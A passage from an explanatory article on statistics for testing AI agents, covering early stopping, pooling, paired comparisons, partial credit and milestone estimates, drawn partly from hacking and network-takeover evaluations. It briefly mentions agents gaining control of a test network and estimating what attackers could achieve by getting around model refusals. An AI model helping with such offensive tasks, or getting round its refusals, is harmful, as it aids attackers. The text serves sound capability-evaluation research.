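### Stopping when the result looks good

A tester could also check the results as they come in and stop as soon as a difference becomes statistically significant, but this makes false alarms more common. An ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a difference that isn't there only if the tester looks once, after a number of runs fixed in advance. Each extra look is another chance for random variation to make the difference look significant, and a tester who stops the first time this happens won't see whether the difference would have faded with more runs.

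*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) recommends a correction used in clinical trials. The tester decides in advance how many times to look at the results and requires stronger evidence at each look, so that the total risk of a false alarm stays at 5%. The table gives the standard values for equally spaced looks.

| Number of looks | Chance of a false alarm without correction | Standard errors required at each look with correction |
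|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.96 |
| 2 | 8% | 2.18 |
| 5 | 14% | 2.41 |
| 10 | 19% | 2.56 |

They tried the method on results from 206 models that interpret images. Stopping once the margin of error reached 2.5 points meant skipping 80% of the 14,400 questions. In comparisons between two models, the method usually skipped at least 60% of the questions when their scores differed by more than 2 points, but typically needed every question when the difference was below 1.2 points.

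The correction relies on the normal approximation, which is poor in small samples. Arviv and colleagues first checked their results after 600 questions, a number few long agent tests reach. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten tests, also describes newer methods that allow a valid check after every result.

When the tester has a yes-or-no question, an older method, the sequential probability ratio test, suits long tasks better. Abraham Wald developed it in the 1940s for quality control, and it stops testing when the data clearly favour one of two hypotheses. Suppose a tester wants to know whether an agent succeeds at a task 50% of the time or only 20%. A close approximation to Wald's rule is to add 2 points for each success, subtract 1 for each failure, and stop once the score is at least 7 or at most −7. The tester can then conclude that the rate is 50% after four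 straight successes, or 20% after seven straight failures.

This rule is wrong less than 4% of the time, whether the true rate is 50% or 20%. It needs 14 runs on average if the rate is 50% and 16 if it is 20%, whereas a fixed-size test with about the same accuracy needs 31. An agent with a rate of 35% would take around 25 runs and would still be classified as either 50% or 20%.

Precision-based rules such as optstop's stop when an estimate is precise enough, whether the result is good or bad, which removes the most obvious source of bias. Pilditch also argues that a Bayesian estimate depends only on the data and the starting assumptions, so it needs no correction for repeated looks at the data. But this doesn't guarantee that 97% intervals will contain the true value in 97% of repeated studies.

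With pass-or-fail results, precision also depends partly on the result, because intervals are narrower near 0 and 100%. Suppose an agent has a true success rate of 80%, and the tester stops after six runs if all succeed and otherwise continues to a total of 28. The agent has a 26% chance of succeeding in all of the first six runs, and the average recorded score will be 84%. Using optstop's Bayesian estimates instead of the raw scores lowers the average to about 82%.

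### Learning from related tasks

Hierarchical models are also useful after a test has finished. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) is a general framework for fitting them to AI test results. It mainly uses partial pooling, which pulls the estimate for each task towards the average of related tasks, most strongly for tasks with few runs.

For example, suppose an agent solves a new task in three out of three runs, but its average success rate on related tasks is 10%. If the related tasks count as ten extra runs, with one success and nine failures, the estimate for the new task is (1 + 3)/(10 + 3), or 31%. This will be closer to the truth than 100% if the tasks are alike.

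But an agent's success rate on a task is often close to 0 or 100%. Luettgau and colleagues ran four models ten times on each of GAIA's 165 questions, and for most questions a model either always succeeded or always failed. If the related tasks follow that pattern, with the same 10% average, three successes in three runs suggest that the agent can do the new task. A beta distribution that puts most tasks near 0 or 100% gives an estimate of 87% instead of 31%.

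Pooling therefore depends on the assumed pattern of success rates, and a small suite provides little data to check that assumption. Luettgau and colleagues reply that Bayesian methods at least make their assumptions explicit, so others can criticise them. Safety testers should be especially careful with pooling when an agent fails most tasks but succeeds at a dangerous one, because the statistical model may treat that success as luck.

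The evidence that pooling helps agent tests is encouraging but limited. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares pooling with three other methods. With pooling, estimates of how much extra reasoning helps an agent were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than with a method that resamples groups of results. But an estimate that depends heavily on its starting assumptions will also be stable, so stability alone doesn't show that it is accurate.

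*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends Bayesian or nonparametric methods for sparse data, but its results show how much the choice of method can matter. Its Bayesian analysis attributed 1 to 11% of the variation in agents' results to models being good at different tasks, while another method attributed 40 to 57%. The paper prefers the Bayesian figures because the data were very unevenly distributed, which probably distorted the other method's estimates.

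### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Testers can also learn more from a small suite by comparing agents task by task. Suppose an old and a new agent attempt the same 20 tasks once each. Both solve eight, neither solves six, and only the new agent solves the other six. The old agent scores 40% and the new one scores 70%.

If the tester ignores which tasks each agent solved, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 11% of the time. But six tasks were solved by only one agent, and it was the new one each time. If the agents were equally good, the same agent would be the one to solve all six only 3% of the time. Comparing the agents task by task therefore makes the result statistically significant without any extra runs.

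With single runs, however, five wins to none would give a p-value of 6%, just short of significance. On a suite of ten long tasks, the new agent would therefore have to solve at least six that the old one failed for the improvement to be significant.

Repeated runs help if the analysis treats them properly. *GraSP* (2026), a paper on how agents combine skills, compares two methods by repeatedly drawing runs at random, then tasks within each run, and using the same draws for both methods. This keeps their results paired and avoids counting repeats of a task as new tasks. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) similarly warns against resampling only the runs.

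*GraSP* had only three runs to resample, though. With three runs, this kind of resampling captures on average only about two thirds of the variance between runs, so its intervals will tend to be too narrow.

A common shortcut for comparing two agents is to calculate an interval for each agent's score and check whether the intervals overlap. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which also adds samples until intervals reach a chosen width, reports a difference only when the intervals don't overlap. If the two scores are equally precise, detecting a difference this way takes about twice as many runs as testing the difference directly, even when the direct test doesn't pair the agents' results.

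Luettgau and colleagues go further and treat two agents as equivalent if one interval lies entirely inside the other. That is a bad rule for small samples. An agent that succeeds in three of six runs has an interval from 14% to 86%, so it would count as equivalent to almost any agent with a precisely measured score in that range.

Pairing doesn't help a tester judge whether an agent has crossed a danger threshold. It also doesn't prevent an unfair token budget or scaffold from distorting the measured difference between agents.

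### Credit for steps completed

Partial credit distinguishes an agent that gets nowhere from one that fails at the last step, while pass-or-fail scoring gives both zero. Partial credit also usually reduces the number of runs needed, because a score between 0 and 1 can't vary more than a pass-or-fail score with the same average. If an agent's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, their variance is 1/12, compared with 1/4 for a pass-or-fail task it passes half the time. The tester then needs a third as many runs for the same precision.

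The optstop results also favor continuous scores, which saved 93 to 97% of runs, compared with 59 to 84% for pass-or-fail scores. But the pass-or-fail tests used different questions and models, so the scoring may not explain the whole gap.

The main weakness of partial credit is that it measures how far an agent gets rather than whether it finishes. An agent that always completes 30 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones would score 94% without ever taking over the network. The last steps may be much harder than the first, so even a precise average is weak evidence of whether the agent can finish.

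For grades from 0 to 10, optstop tracks the most common grade rather than the average, and even this small difference can matter. In one setting, Pilditch replayed the results in 15 different orders, and the interval missed the average grade every time.

Partial credit often requires a judge as well. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) objects to the common practice of running statistics directly on an AI judge's raw scores. If the judge is consistently too generous, more runs will reduce the random error, but the average score will still be too high.

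In 2024 Google DeepMind used intermediate steps differently, to estimate success rates too small to measure directly. Its milestone method divides a task into stages. When the agent fails a stage, the testers supply a solution and let it try the next one. They then multiply the success rates for the stages:

P(success) = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_k

where q_i is the chance of passing stage i once the earlier stages are complete. With five stages and a 30% chance at each, the agent would complete the whole task 0.24% of the time. A hundred full runs would have a 78% chance of containing no success at all. Twenty attempts at each stage would usually give an estimate within about a factor of two, and each attempt would be shorter than a full run.

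The method assumes that how an agent passes one stage doesn't affect its chances at the next. Suppose half of an agent's runs start with a good plan and pass each of two stages 90% of the time, while the other half start with a bad plan and pass each stage 10% of the time. The agent completes 41% of full runs. But if it makes a new plan at each stage, the tester measures a 50% pass rate for each stage and multiplies the two rates to get 25%.

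Researchers including staff at Apollo Research examined the method later in 2024 and found that it reduced the variance but underestimated the true success rate on many real tasks. Underestimation is dangerous in a safety test because it makes an agent seem less capable than it is. The AI Security Institute's network tests instead count how many steps an agent completes without help, which avoids the multiplication but gives no estimate of a very small success rate.

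### Reading why runs failed

Researchers can sometimes learn why an agent failed by reading the record of the run, which they can't learn from the score. In its study of 6,390 logs from short hacking tasks, AISI first had people read a selection of failed runs from ten tasks. It then used simple measurements, keyword searches and another language model to look for the same problems more widely.

The model that had so often refused stood out because its logs were so long. The logs filled with its refusals had about 800 messages each, and it had used the answer-submission tool 60,000 times in 710 runs. A keyword search found refusals in 10% of a second model's logs and warnings about the developer's usage policy in 31%.

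Other models gave up without refusing. After an initial attempt, they asked for more information, declared the task impossible or told the user what to do next. Three models used a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, although the scaffold was designed for them to use one in nearly every message. AISI suggests that better prompts might have fixed this. If so, some of the recorded failures came from poor elicitation rather than a lack of hacking skill.

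Given these findings, a tester should account for refusals when reading a score. If an agent succeeds in two of ten runs and refuses in three, its success rate is 20% overall but 29% in the seven runs it attempted. The second figure is closer to what an attacker could achieve by getting around the refusals, though it could be too high if the agent refused mainly on the hardest tasks.

Reading logs is slow and depends on judgement. AISI had no strict procedure for its manual review, ran its language-model checks on only some of the logs, and assumed those checks were accurate. It recommends choosing logs so that testers can put a statistical limit on how common a problem could be. For example, if a tester reads 30 randomly chosen logs and finds no refusals, the 95% upper bound on the share of runs with a refusal is 10%.
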